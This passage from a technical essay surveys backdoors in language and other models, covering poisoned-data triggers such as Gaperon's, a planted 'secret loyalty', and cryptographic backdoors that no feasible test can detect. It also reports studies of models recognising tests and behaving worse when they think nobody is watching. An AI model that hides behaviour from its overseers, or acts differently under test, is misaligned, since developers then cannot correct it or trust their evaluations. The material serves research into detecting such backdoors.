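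That last comparison is with a proper clean model, but benchmark scores, like clean accuracy in the geography quiz, don't measure how closely two models agree. A model that never answers in German without the trigger could still have changed considerably in how it answers in English. These results are consistent with the close match that Lamerton and Roger found, but they don't show that these models match as closely.

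When Souly and colleagues continued to train the Pythia models on clean data, the language switch slowly became less reliable. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's 2024 study was of sleeper agents, backdoored language models that act helpfully until their trigger appears and harmfully afterwards. Lamerton and Roger cite it as showing that hidden behaviour can outlast standard safety training.

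### The Gaperon models

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted backdoors in models trained on far more text, two to four trillion tokens. The models are open, cover French and English, and have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. A trigger of three Latin words makes them continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The researchers chose harmless payloads and released the models so that others could study backdoors and try to detect them.

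The training data contained 25,600 examples of each trigger, and the models saw each example once. Godey and colleagues then added the triggers to 1,000 web documents newer than the training data. The French trigger worked on 91.2% of them in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger's rates were at most two percentage points lower.

The trigger was less exact than intended. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three Latin words in the 8B model. Four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked about 70% of the time. Someone searching for the trigger would not need to guess the order, but this helps only a little because a list of 20,000 words still allows more than a trillion different sets of three.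 Kulumba and colleagues mainly studied how the trigger works inside the model. So did Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, who found that the trigger partly uses the same components as ordinary French and German.

Gaperon also shows why a clean model for comparison can be hard to obtain. Lamerton and Roger could compare their models with the originals because they had planted the loyalty by fine-tuning. The Gaperon triggers were in the data from the first stage of training, so there is no clean earlier version to compare with. Measuring the KL divergence would require repeating the training on trillions of tokens without the poisoned examples, and random differences between the two runs would still account for part of the result.

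Benchmark scores can't replace a comparison with a clean model, because they don't show whether a backdoor caused a model's poor performance. The Gaperon models score below several comparable models on standard benchmarks, which Godey and colleagues attribute mainly to their choice of training data and limited computing resources. This explanation is much more plausible than harm from the backdoors, given how few of the examples were poisoned.

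### Backdoors that damage the model

Attackers do not always achieve a close match. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, planted backdoors in models that transcribe speech. The trigger was a particular person's natural voice, so the attacker would not need to supply it once the model was in use. In the main experiment, the target was the actor Judi Dench, and the payload replaced whatever she said with a fixed sentence.

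On recordings of other people, most of the models made more mistakes than before. The share of words that OpenAI's Whisper-medium got wrong rose from 3.5% to 4.2% on a benchmark whose recordings were in its training data, and from 6.7% to 13.2% on one new to it. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that handles both sound and text, the error rate on the new benchmark rose from 5.9% to about 31%, an increase that any owner who had kept the original scores would notice. The payload also appeared in about a quarter of the clips.

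Krčo and colleagues also trained the models to tell speakers apart, so the backdoor may not have caused all the damage. A larger Qwen model even made fewer mistakes than before on two of the three benchmarks.

A text model can also produce its payload without the trigger, especially if training stops too early. For comparison with the secret loyalty, Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B model to print a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase. It soon responded to the phrase every time, but at one point it printed the sentence on 21% of inputs without the phrase. Much more training reduced this to 1%. A close match therefore depends on how long the attacker trains the model as well as on the method, and an attacker who stops too early may leave a backdoor that ordinary tests can find.

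### Planted backdoors and models nobody tampered with

Someone deliberately put a backdoor in each of these models. The experiments measure how well a developer can hide a behaviour, but they don't estimate how many models have backdoors. A company that trains its own model on data it trusts might reasonably conclude that the argument about backdoors does not apply to it.

This does not affect the logical point, which needs only one pair of models, but it matters a great deal when judging how worried to be about a particular model.

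Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that researchers use backdoored models as stand-ins because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Researchers hope that methods for detecting backdoored models will also work on natural cases.

Planted backdoors could be a misleading stand-in for bad behaviours that arise naturally, because they may be unusually narrow. Lamerton and Roger had to train on near misses to confine the model's loyalty to the intended politician and type of user. Without these examples, the loyalty also appeared in about a fifth of similar conversations. Developers of an ordinary model don't train it to confine a bad behaviour they don't know about, so one that arose naturally would probably also appear in similar conversations, giving testers a better chance of seeing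 it.

The exception is the condition of being tested, which ordinary training could teach a model to respond to without anyone intending it. Developers correct the bad behaviour they observe, and they observe much of it in tests, so a model that can tell a test from real use could learn to behave well mainly in tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real conversations.

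Recognising a test does harm only if the model then behaves differently. For the system card, or safety report, of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and repeated its automated audits. According to the passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", in particular cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. It had little effect on other evaluations.

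Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to assist with misuse in real conversations than in tests, in which case the tests would have understated the risk. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then be equally suspicious of a real attempt, and the researchers had only disabled one of its defences. Mowshowitz comments that it should not be difficult to find out which explanation is right. Until someone does, the experiment is only suggestive evidence that the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it.

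*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar result from an experiment on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing evaluation awareness sometimes produced more bad responses. The model had become more aware of tests late in training, which fits the idea that ordinary training can teach a model to recognise them. Hua and colleagues have also deliberately trained models to act differently in evaluations.

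Models often do not say when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests contained internal signs that the model suspected one. Of individual turns, 0.8% mentioned a suspicion without such signs, while 6.5% showed the signs without any mention in the output, so someone who read only the output would miss most of these cases.

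This makes a perfect test score harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test, which is part of the reason that *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the result. The post does not prove that Astra behaves differently elsewhere. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

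Test recognition resembles a backdoor because the model's behaviour depends on a condition that tests don't vary. But nobody has to choose the condition or keep it secret, and no attacker has to supply it. The effect in Claude Opus 4.6 was also modest, whereas Gaperon's triggers worked almost every time in the larger models.

Backdoored models and models that recognise tests also differ in where bad behaviour would appear. A backdoor's trigger is absent from tests and from nearly all real use, so the bad behaviour would rarely appear. A model that recognises tests behaves well in response to a cue that tests contain and most real conversations lack. Any bad behaviour would therefore be fairly common in real use, and a developer could find it by comparing real conversations with test transcripts.

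Likewise, a predictor scored only on tests could be nearly perfect on them and still be wrong about how the model treats its users. Scoring it on a large random sample of real conversations would reveal that error, but would still miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the sample.

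## Backdoors that no feasible testing can find

Testers who don't know what to look for are unlikely to find a rare trigger. Someone who reads the model's code or sees the trigger in use is more likely to discover it, and Srivastava's limit on what testers can achieve covers neither case. Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to build a backdoor whose trigger can't be worked out even in those cases.

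In the example of the bank that outsources its loan classifier, the dishonest firm, Snoogle, sells refused applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change. A careful bank would measure the classifier's accuracy on realistic applications, and would also alter a few digits in refused applications to see whether any were then approved. The question is whether any such test could find the backdoor.

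### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first, Backdoor, trains a model and returns a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model gives the output the attacker wants.

To define undetectability, they imagine a distinguisher, a program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. If it outputs 1 for 50.1% of backdoored models and 50.0% of clean ones, it has an advantage of 0.1 percentage points. The two sorts of model are computationally indistinguishable if, for every feasible distinguisher A,

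$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{clean})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{backdoored})=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The security parameter n roughly measures key length, and the right-hand side stands for any quantity that shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/n, as 2^-n does. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A black-box distinguisher can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs.

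The definition describes what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't give the number of years needed to break any particular key. Cryptographers estimate that from the best attacks they know.

### A trigger made from a checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that needs no cryptography. They divide the numbers in an input into n groups and choose a secret string of n bits, one per group. The backdoor activates if every group whose bit is 1 has an odd count of non-negative numbers and every group whose bit is 0 has an even count. The model then outputs the sign of one further number, chosen in advance. If any group fails the check, the model gives the original network's answer.

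With three groups, one input in eight would pass by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n = 2048 groups, which makes the probability 2^-2048, or about 3 × 10^-617. But anyone who knows the secret can make any input pass by flipping one sign in each group with the wrong parity. They can also choose the answer by flipping at most n + 1 signs in total.

Even in this version, a tester with only black-box access cannot feasibly find the backdoor, because each test has a 2^-n chance of success and failures give almost no help in choosing the next one. But the secret string is stored in the network, so anyone who reads the network can use the backdoor. Triggered inputs also reveal the string. Someone who knows the grouping can read the whole string off a single example by counting signs, and someone who doesn't can collect more examples and solve for the pattern they share.

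### One-way functions and signatures

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The usual example is multiplying two large primes. A laptop can do this instantly, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

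A one-way function f would partly fix the checksum's weakness. The attacker could choose a random password s, store only f(s) in the model, and have the backdoor activate whenever applying f to part of the input gives f(s). Someone reading the code would see f(s) but couldn't work out s. However, using the password once would expose it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) makes this point about a similar design, in which one secret value activates the backdoor on every input.

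Digital signatures fix the other half. A signature scheme has three parts:

- Key generation produces a secret signing key and a matching verification key, which can be public.
- Signing turns a message and the signing key into a signature, a string of bits that depends on both.
- Verification takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects.

The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no feasible attacker with the verification key has more than a negligible chance of producing a new valid message-signature pair, even after obtaining signatures on as many messages as they like. In 1988, Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first scheme with a rigorous security proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Cryptographers later showed how to build a strongly unforgeable scheme from any one-way function.

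### The signature backdoor

In the main construction, the model's input is a string of bits in three parts. Most of it, w, is the application itself. A single bit y encodes the answer the attacker wants, and the last n bits, σ, are the place for a signature. If h is the clean model, with outputs between −1 and 1, and vk is the verification key, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \text{Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

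Suppose +1 means approval. For a refused customer, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs the pair (w, y) with its secret key and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The last n bits of an honest application almost certainly don't form a valid signature, so the output is the clean model's.

The bank example makes this look easier than it would be. A signature in a widely used scheme is about 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits, and the last digits of a loan request can't hold that many, so the proof requires an input longer than n + 1 bits. Images have far more room. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, attached a signature verifier to image classifiers and hid the message and signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changing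 the last bit of a few hundred or a few thousand of them would be invisible.

### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, meaning that examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone make new ones. The underlying condition is that one-way functions exist, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the minimal cryptographic assumption. If one-way functions didn't exist, these signatures would be impossible and much of the internet's security would be lost.

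The proof turns any successful search for a difference into a forgery:

1. Suppose that a program T receives the backdoored model's complete code, but not the signing key, and with probability p finds an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ.
2. The models give the same output unless the verifier accepts, so T's input must contain a valid signature σ on the message (w, y).
3. A would-be forger who has only a verification key can train a clean model, attach a verifier that uses this key, and run T on the result. None of this requires the signing key.
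4. With probability p, T returns an input that contains a valid signature, and the forger copies it out. Nobody with the signing key ever signed that message.
5. Forgery is infeasible by assumption, so p must be negligible.

A tester with black-box access who only wants to know whether a backdoor exists does no better. Until a query contains a valid signature, the backdoored model replies exactly as the clean model would, so the tester can't tell which one is answering. The forger can check each of the tester's queries with the verification key and keep any that passes, so a tester who often succeeded would let the forger succeed just as often. The argument is the same whether the tester writes all the queries in advance or chooses each one after seeing the earlier replies.

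The proof also covers tests on ordinary inputs. If real loan applications contained valid signatures with any noticeable probability, someone could forge signatures just by collecting applications, but the proof assumes that forging is infeasible. The backdoored model's accuracy on real applications therefore differs at most negligibly from the clean model's.

### What the proof adds to rarity

A tester looking for a random ten-token trigger had too many possibilities to try and no clue which was right. When the trigger is a signature, the tester can have a perfect description of it. Every application has a version that opens the backdoor, and anyone with the verification key can recognise one immediately, but computing one without the signing key is very hard. For common signature schemes, the best known attacks on ordinary computers take around 2^128 steps, or about 10^19 years at a trillion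 steps a second.

This largely answers the objection that testers can choose their inputs, because even knowing exactly what sort of trigger to look for doesn't help. A predictor of the clean model would get the same score on the backdoored one for any set of inputs, however strange, that a tester could feasibly assemble without the signing key.

The bank's robustness tests can't reliably detect the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a program that could correctly certify whether a classifier has adversarial examples would also distinguish backdoored models from robust clean ones, because a backdoored model has an adversarial example for every input. No certifier limited to feasible queries can reliably tell the two apart. A certifier that reads the code could at least refuse to certify a model with a verifier attached.

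### Seeing the trigger in use

If the bank catches a customer who used the cleaning service, the bank has a triggered application to study. A customer who wants to start a rival service has one too. If the trigger were the phrase "Quartz ledger:", that one example would be enough to trigger the backdoor at will. Here the signature covers the name, income and everything else in w, so it won't work on a different application, although resubmitting the identical one would still work.

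The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers. Both have the model, but one can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. The backdoor is non-replicable if seeing these examples increases the attacker's chance of producing a new input that fools the model by at most a negligible amount. The definition needs this comparison because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples, which an attacker might find without using the backdoor.

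To see why the signature version qualifies, suppose someone studies many cleaned applications and then produces a new one that fools the model. If it contains a valid signature, they have forged it. If it doesn't, the clean model is giving the answer, and they didn't need the examples, because they could have generated their own pair of keys, put the verification key into a copy of the model and made as many practice examples as they wanted.

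This means that an investigator who catches one triggered input can prove that something is wrong but is no closer to producing another. Ordinary trained backdoors are easier to investigate, because investigators can take a trigger apart and vary it to learn which inputs set off the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning the model afterwards

A bank that can't detect the backdoor might try to remove it by training the model further on the bank's own data. It is reasonable to hope this works for backdoors that come from poisoned data, because Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor.

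Further training fails to remove most natural versions of the signature backdoor. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss on the training examples. None of the bank's examples contains a valid signature, so the verifier rejects all of them. If the verifier's last step is a threshold, it still rejects them after tiny changes to its weights. The loss then stays the same, so gradient descent doesn't change those weights, while the rest of the network learns normally.

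Goldwasser and colleagues also proved more generally that anyone can make a whole network immune to gradient descent. They place three copies of the network side by side and add an output unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. The output therefore has zero gradient with respect to every weight, so gradient descent on any loss computed from the output never changes the weights. The new network computes the same function, is roughly three times the size and has one extra layer.

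This general version would be easy to notice, because an owner who fine-tuned the network would see that nothing changed. The narrower version, with only the verifier frozen, is more worrying because fine-tuning would appear to work. Neither version resists every way of altering a network. Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, acts even where the gradient is zero, and random noise added to all the weights at once could disturb all three copies.

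The backdoor should also be easy to lose when someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs instead of copying its weights, because those outputs would contain no trace of it. Ngo and colleagues make the same point about watermarks, which are signature checks that an owner attaches to a model to prove ownership. Such a check survives fine-tuning because it is separate from the network, but it doesn't protect against someone training a new model this way.

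### A verifier that anyone can see

The most serious limitation of this construction is that Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier. Quanta Magazine quotes Kim, one of the four, as saying that the verifier might be a piece of Python code that checks for the "evil mechanism". A bank that reads the code could find the verifier and delete it. It could also run the verifier on old applications to see who had cheated.

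Finding a signature check in a model doesn't prove bad intent. Ngo and colleagues propose such checks for watermarking, for giving correct predictions only to authorised users, and for tracing which customer leaked a model. A seller might offer one of these explanations if a buyer finds an unexplained check, but the buyer would be wise to have the check removed anyway.

An attacker could make the verifier look more like an ordinary part of the network. Any circuit of simple logical operations can become a neural network, and Goldwasser and colleagues work out a compact example. They use a signature scheme in which a signature is valid if it satisfies a set of linear equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The verifier needs four layers:

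1. Multiply each bit of the message by each bit of the signature.
2. Combine the products as the equations require and apply a sine function, which repeats at regular intervals and so handles the wrapping around.
3. Check that each result is close enough to zero.
4. Accept only if every check succeeds.

A network that already has four or more layers would not need to become deeper. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove that this hides the verifier, and a block of sine functions would stand out in a network that used none elsewhere. Stronger methods can hide a backdoor from someone who inspects the weights, but they require further assumptions or work only on certain kinds of network.

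Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot through a website has only black-box access and never sees the weights, and the same is true of most outside auditors. To them, a verifier written in plain Python on the company's server would be as undetectable as the theorem guarantees.

### Built by hand

An attacker creates a signature backdoor by writing the verifier and attaching it to a finished model. The theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one. Kim says in BINUS University's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the result means existing machine-learning algorithms could have backdoors, not that all of them do.

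Training may also have difficulty creating a signature verifier. Gradient descent builds an ability through small changes that each reduce the loss, but an almost correct verifier is useless because it would accept either no valid signatures or many invalid ones. The flat gradient that protects a finished verifier from fine-tuning would also make one hard to learn.

The backdoors that researchers have trained into language models can activate on inputs that only resemble the trigger. Gaperon's three Latin words usually worked even in the wrong order, and the secret loyalty spread to similar politicians unless the training data included near misses. A signature backdoor is exact, since changing a single bit of the signed message invalidates the signature. The theorem establishes that a model can match a clean one on every feasible test and still contain a backdoor, but it is poor evidence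 about how well a backdoor planted through poisoned data would survive the same tests.

### From a classifier to a language model

The theorem concerns models that return a single number, whereas a language model returns a probability for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens. The proof still works because it uses only the fact that the two models agree whenever the verifier rejects. An attacker could attach a verifier to a language model without changing its next-token probabilities on any text that lacks a valid signature. The KL divergence on such text would be zero, compared with 0.0043 nats per token for the secret loyalty in the 7B model.

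Long replies don't make the backdoor easier to find. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model could write a valid signature by accident and trigger its own backdoor. But if a clean language model produced valid signatures with any noticeable probability, running it would be a feasible way to forge them, which the signature scheme is assumed to rule out.

The claim that a small change to the input is enough to trigger the backdoor holds less well for text, which has no low-order digits in which to hide a signature. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 15.6 bits, so a 512-bit signature would take at least 33 tokens. These would look like gibberish, which is good enough if nobody reads the prompt. An attacker could instead encode the signature in choices between synonyms, but at one bit per choice, this would take 512 choices and a very long prompt.

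Non-replicability also becomes harder to achieve. The attacker has to sign everything in the input except the signature itself, but a chatbot's input usually includes a system prompt that the attacker can't see and that may contain the day's date. In practice, the attacker would probably sign only a block of the user's text. Anyone who saw the signed block could paste it into another conversation and trigger the backdoor again, though they couldn't sign a block with different contents.

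*LoRo-Mark* (2026), which borrows the idea of a secret key to watermark agents, argues that constructions for classifiers can't be reused directly for agents, because an agent's behaviour also includes plans, tool calls and reasoning over several steps. A watermark has to remain recognisable in all that behaviour, whereas a single triggered reply or tool call may be enough for a backdoor to do damage.

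## Backdoors hidden from a reader of the weights

A bank that can read its loan classifier's code can find a signature verifier and delete it. To hide a backdoor from such a bank, an attacker has to make the model's full description, including its weights, look like that of a clean model. Cryptographers call this property white-box undetectability, where "white-box" means that the tester has the model's full description.

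Training uses random numbers, so two honest runs on the same data produce different weights, and comparing a model's weights with those of one particular clean model doesn't show whether it has a backdoor. The definition therefore compares two procedures. A tester receives a model that came from either the honest procedure or the attacker's and has to say which. Whether the tester can tell depends heavily on what the honest procedure is, and each known result applies only to certain kinds of model and training.

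### Tampering with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor of this kind in 2022 for a learning method called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer. Each unit i in that layer starts with a list of random weights g_i, drawn from a normal distribution, and a random number b_i, and training never changes either. For an input x, a list of d numbers, the unit computes

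$$\cos\left(2\pi\left(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i\right)\right),$$

where ⟨g_i, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training only decides how much each unit counts towards a weighted sum, and the classifier answers yes or no according to the sign of that sum.

The attacker runs this procedure faithfully on the client's data and cheats only when drawing the random weights. Adding a whole number inside the inner brackets leaves the cosine unchanged, while adding a whole number plus a half reverses its sign. The attacker therefore picks a secret key k, also a list of d numbers, and draws every g_i so that ⟨g_i, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. If a unit's inner bracket was 0.1 and the key adds 3.5, the unit's value changes from 0.81 to −0.81. Adding k to an input reverses the sign of every unit, so the weighted sum changes sign and the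 answer flips, regardless of the result of training.

A tester who knew k could confirm the tampering immediately. Without k, the lists g_i look like ordinary normal draws. As points in d dimensions, they form a round cloud that the attacker has divided into thin parallel layers, visible only along the secret direction. Some existing backdoor detection methods search for directions in which data vary unusually, and Goldwasser and colleagues explain why these methods fail here.

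"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that detecting one of the backdoors it describes is at least as hard as a standard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find a nearly shortest step between two grid points, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on its difficulty. The proof holds even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the attacker claims to have drawn.

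Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The attacker chooses a secret direction with few non-zero entries, which serves as the key, and makes the random weights vary more along it than they would in a clean network. Adding the key to an input spreads out the values that reach the units. Because the units replace negative values with zero, a wider spread raises their average output, which the attacker can use to raise the network's score. Finding the direction is an instance of sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible for reasons unrelated to lattices.

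### What the Fourier-feature key is worth

Unlike the signature backdoor, the Fourier-feature backdoor is easy to replicate. The key is the difference between an input and its altered version, so anyone who has both can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor on any input.

Proof that the firm ran the right algorithm on the right data wouldn't rule out this backdoor, because the firm can plant it through its choice of random numbers. The client would also have to supply those numbers or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving a training run correct takes considerably more work than the run itself. Such a proof is also of little use to a client who is paying for the firm's expertise as well as its computers.

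*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. It reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the key as a great advantage because its holder needs to move an input only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, these distances are 10 and 100, ignoring constants. But the √d figure comes from general results about how far a typical input can be from a classifier's boundary, and particular classifiers may be easier to fool.

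The criticism doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable. If the outsider's method worked on backdoored networks but not on clean ones, it would be a feasible test for the backdoor, which the proof rules out. Clean networks of this kind must therefore be just as easy to fool. A bank that used one would be vulnerable even if it had hired an honest firm, and the dishonest firm's key would be worth little to customers because they could get better results without it.

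### Obfuscating the whole model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis and colleagues, covers far more kinds of network, but only once they have been obfuscated. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job at a comparable speed but nobody can understand its code.

Two programs of the same size can give the same output on every input, as when one computes (a + b)² and the other computes a² + 2ab + b². If one of them is put through indistinguishability obfuscation, no feasible algorithm can determine from the result which one it was. Cryptographers have designed obfuscators that achieve this if certain well-studied problems are hard.

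This guarantee doesn't directly hide a backdoor, because a backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted that naive obfuscation would not be enough. Kalavasis and colleagues solve the problem with a pseudorandom generator, a function that turns a short random seed into a string twice as long, which no feasible test can distinguish from a truly random string.

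Suppose the seed has 128 bits. The attacker picks a secret seed, stretches it to 256 bits and stores only the result in the model. A hidden rule then stretches part of each input in the same way and switches on the payload if the result matches the stored string. The reasoning that makes this undetectable after obfuscation has three steps:

1. Replace the stored string with 256 truly random bits. Anyone who could notice the change would have broken the pseudorandom generator.
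2. There are 2^256 strings of 256 bits but only 2^128 seeds, so the chance that any seed at all produces the random string is at most 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39. The rule can almost certainly never be satisfied.
3. A model with a rule that can never be satisfied gives the same output as the clean model on every input. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore makes the two impossible to tell apart, provided that someone has padded the clean model to the same size.

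No feasible test can detect either change, so none can distinguish the obfuscated backdoored model from the obfuscated clean one.

Using the seed once would reveal it, so for classifiers Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid digital signature on the leading digits of the input. The trailing digits hold the seed and the signature. The backdoor is then both non-replicable and white-box undetectable, a combination Goldwasser and colleagues had left as an open problem.

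Obfuscators work on circuits of simple logical operations, so Kalavasis and colleagues convert the trained network into such a circuit, obfuscate it and convert the result back into a network. The conversion to a circuit keeps only the first k binary digits of each input number. If the network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most L/2^k. With L = 100 and k = 20, this bound is about 0.0001.

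### Honest models must be obfuscated too

The theorem compares an obfuscated backdoored model with an obfuscated clean one. If honest firms deliver ordinary weights, a bank that receives an obfuscated network can see that the network is unusual and refuse it, even though the bank can't tell whether it contains a backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have good reasons to obfuscate their models, because weights can reveal a firm's methods and sometimes parts of its training data, which may be confidential. They compare the practice to Microsoft selling Office as machine code without publishing the source code. Developers who now keep their best models on their own servers could release obfuscated versions for customers to run themselves.

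This doesn't describe current practice, though it may be a reasonable prediction about a world where obfuscation takes little compute. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa say they are so inefficient that they are far from practical. Obfuscation is also meant to stop people from reusing parts of a network for other tasks, so a buyer who wants to adapt a model would have a reason to reject an obfuscated one even without worrying about backdoors.

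### Hiding the seed in a prompt

Text has no low-order digits to hold a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a secret message inside an innocent one. The function takes a prompt and a string of bits and returns an altered prompt, and a matching function recovers the bits.

In their example, the sender and receiver agree on a typical misspelling of each word. The correct spelling stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1. The released language model contains two complete models, one honest and one malicious. It decodes every prompt into bits, stretches them into a longer string and compares the result with the stored string. If the two match, the malicious model writes the reply. Otherwise the honest model does, with exactly the next-token probabilities it would give on its own, so anything that predicts the honest model predicts the released model equally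 well on ordinary prompts. Once the whole released model is obfuscated, reading its weights doesn't help find the backdoor either.

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable steganographic function exists and don't build one. This matters because a reader would notice the spelling scheme. A 128-bit seed needs at least 128 words, and about 64 of them would contain mistakes, since about half the bits of a random seed are 1. The owner could also run prompts through a spelling corrector first. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge this defence but expect attackers could adapt to it.

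They also drop the signature for language models, because a prompt has no obvious division into important and unimportant digits. The seed alone activates the backdoor, and someone who recovered the seed from one prompt could hide it in any other. They leave both defining and achieving non-replicability for language models to later work.

### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 study networks closer to those in use: *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues). Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa describe both briefly. Choudhary and colleagues hide a sparse secret in the parameters of already trained image classifiers. They base their claim of undetectability on sparse PCA, as in the 2022 ReLU construction, and support it with extensive experiments.

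Eggen and colleagues place their backdoor in a classifier's latent space, the internal representation it computes from an image. They report that the backdoor withstood several defences applied after training. Such experiments provide evidence about existing defences, but a better defence could still succeed. A proof based on a computationally hard problem rules out every feasible way of detecting a backdoor. The model's owner might still disable it without detecting it, for example by adding random noise to every input.

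### Undetectable even with unlimited time

All the guarantees so far are computational, meaning that they assume a tester with limited computing time. They would fail if someone found a fast algorithm for the underlying problem. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test can do noticeably better than guessing, however long it runs. The largest advantage any test can have equals the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored models' descriptions. If the distance is 0.1 and half of all models are backdoored, a tester who examines one model can judge it correctly at most 55% of the time.

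Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that an attacker can plant a statistically undetectable backdoor in any deep network that satisfies three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a table of random normal draws with m rows and n columns. Here m is much smaller than n, and training never changes the table.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so a small change in what they receive can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
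3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values 0 to 255 in an image.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa defend these constraints as reasonable. Random first layers are a known way to shrink data with little computation, and some engineers limit how much a network stretches distances to protect it against adversarial examples. But the second constraint excludes most ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts images into ten categories must reduce each image to ten scores, which usually requires a later layer that discards information. They therefore ran their demonstration on an embedding model, which converts each image into a long list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists.

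### Collisions instead of flipped answers

To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and draws every row of the table A so that its product with z is almost zero. For any input x,

$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax.$$

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the network gives nearly the same output.

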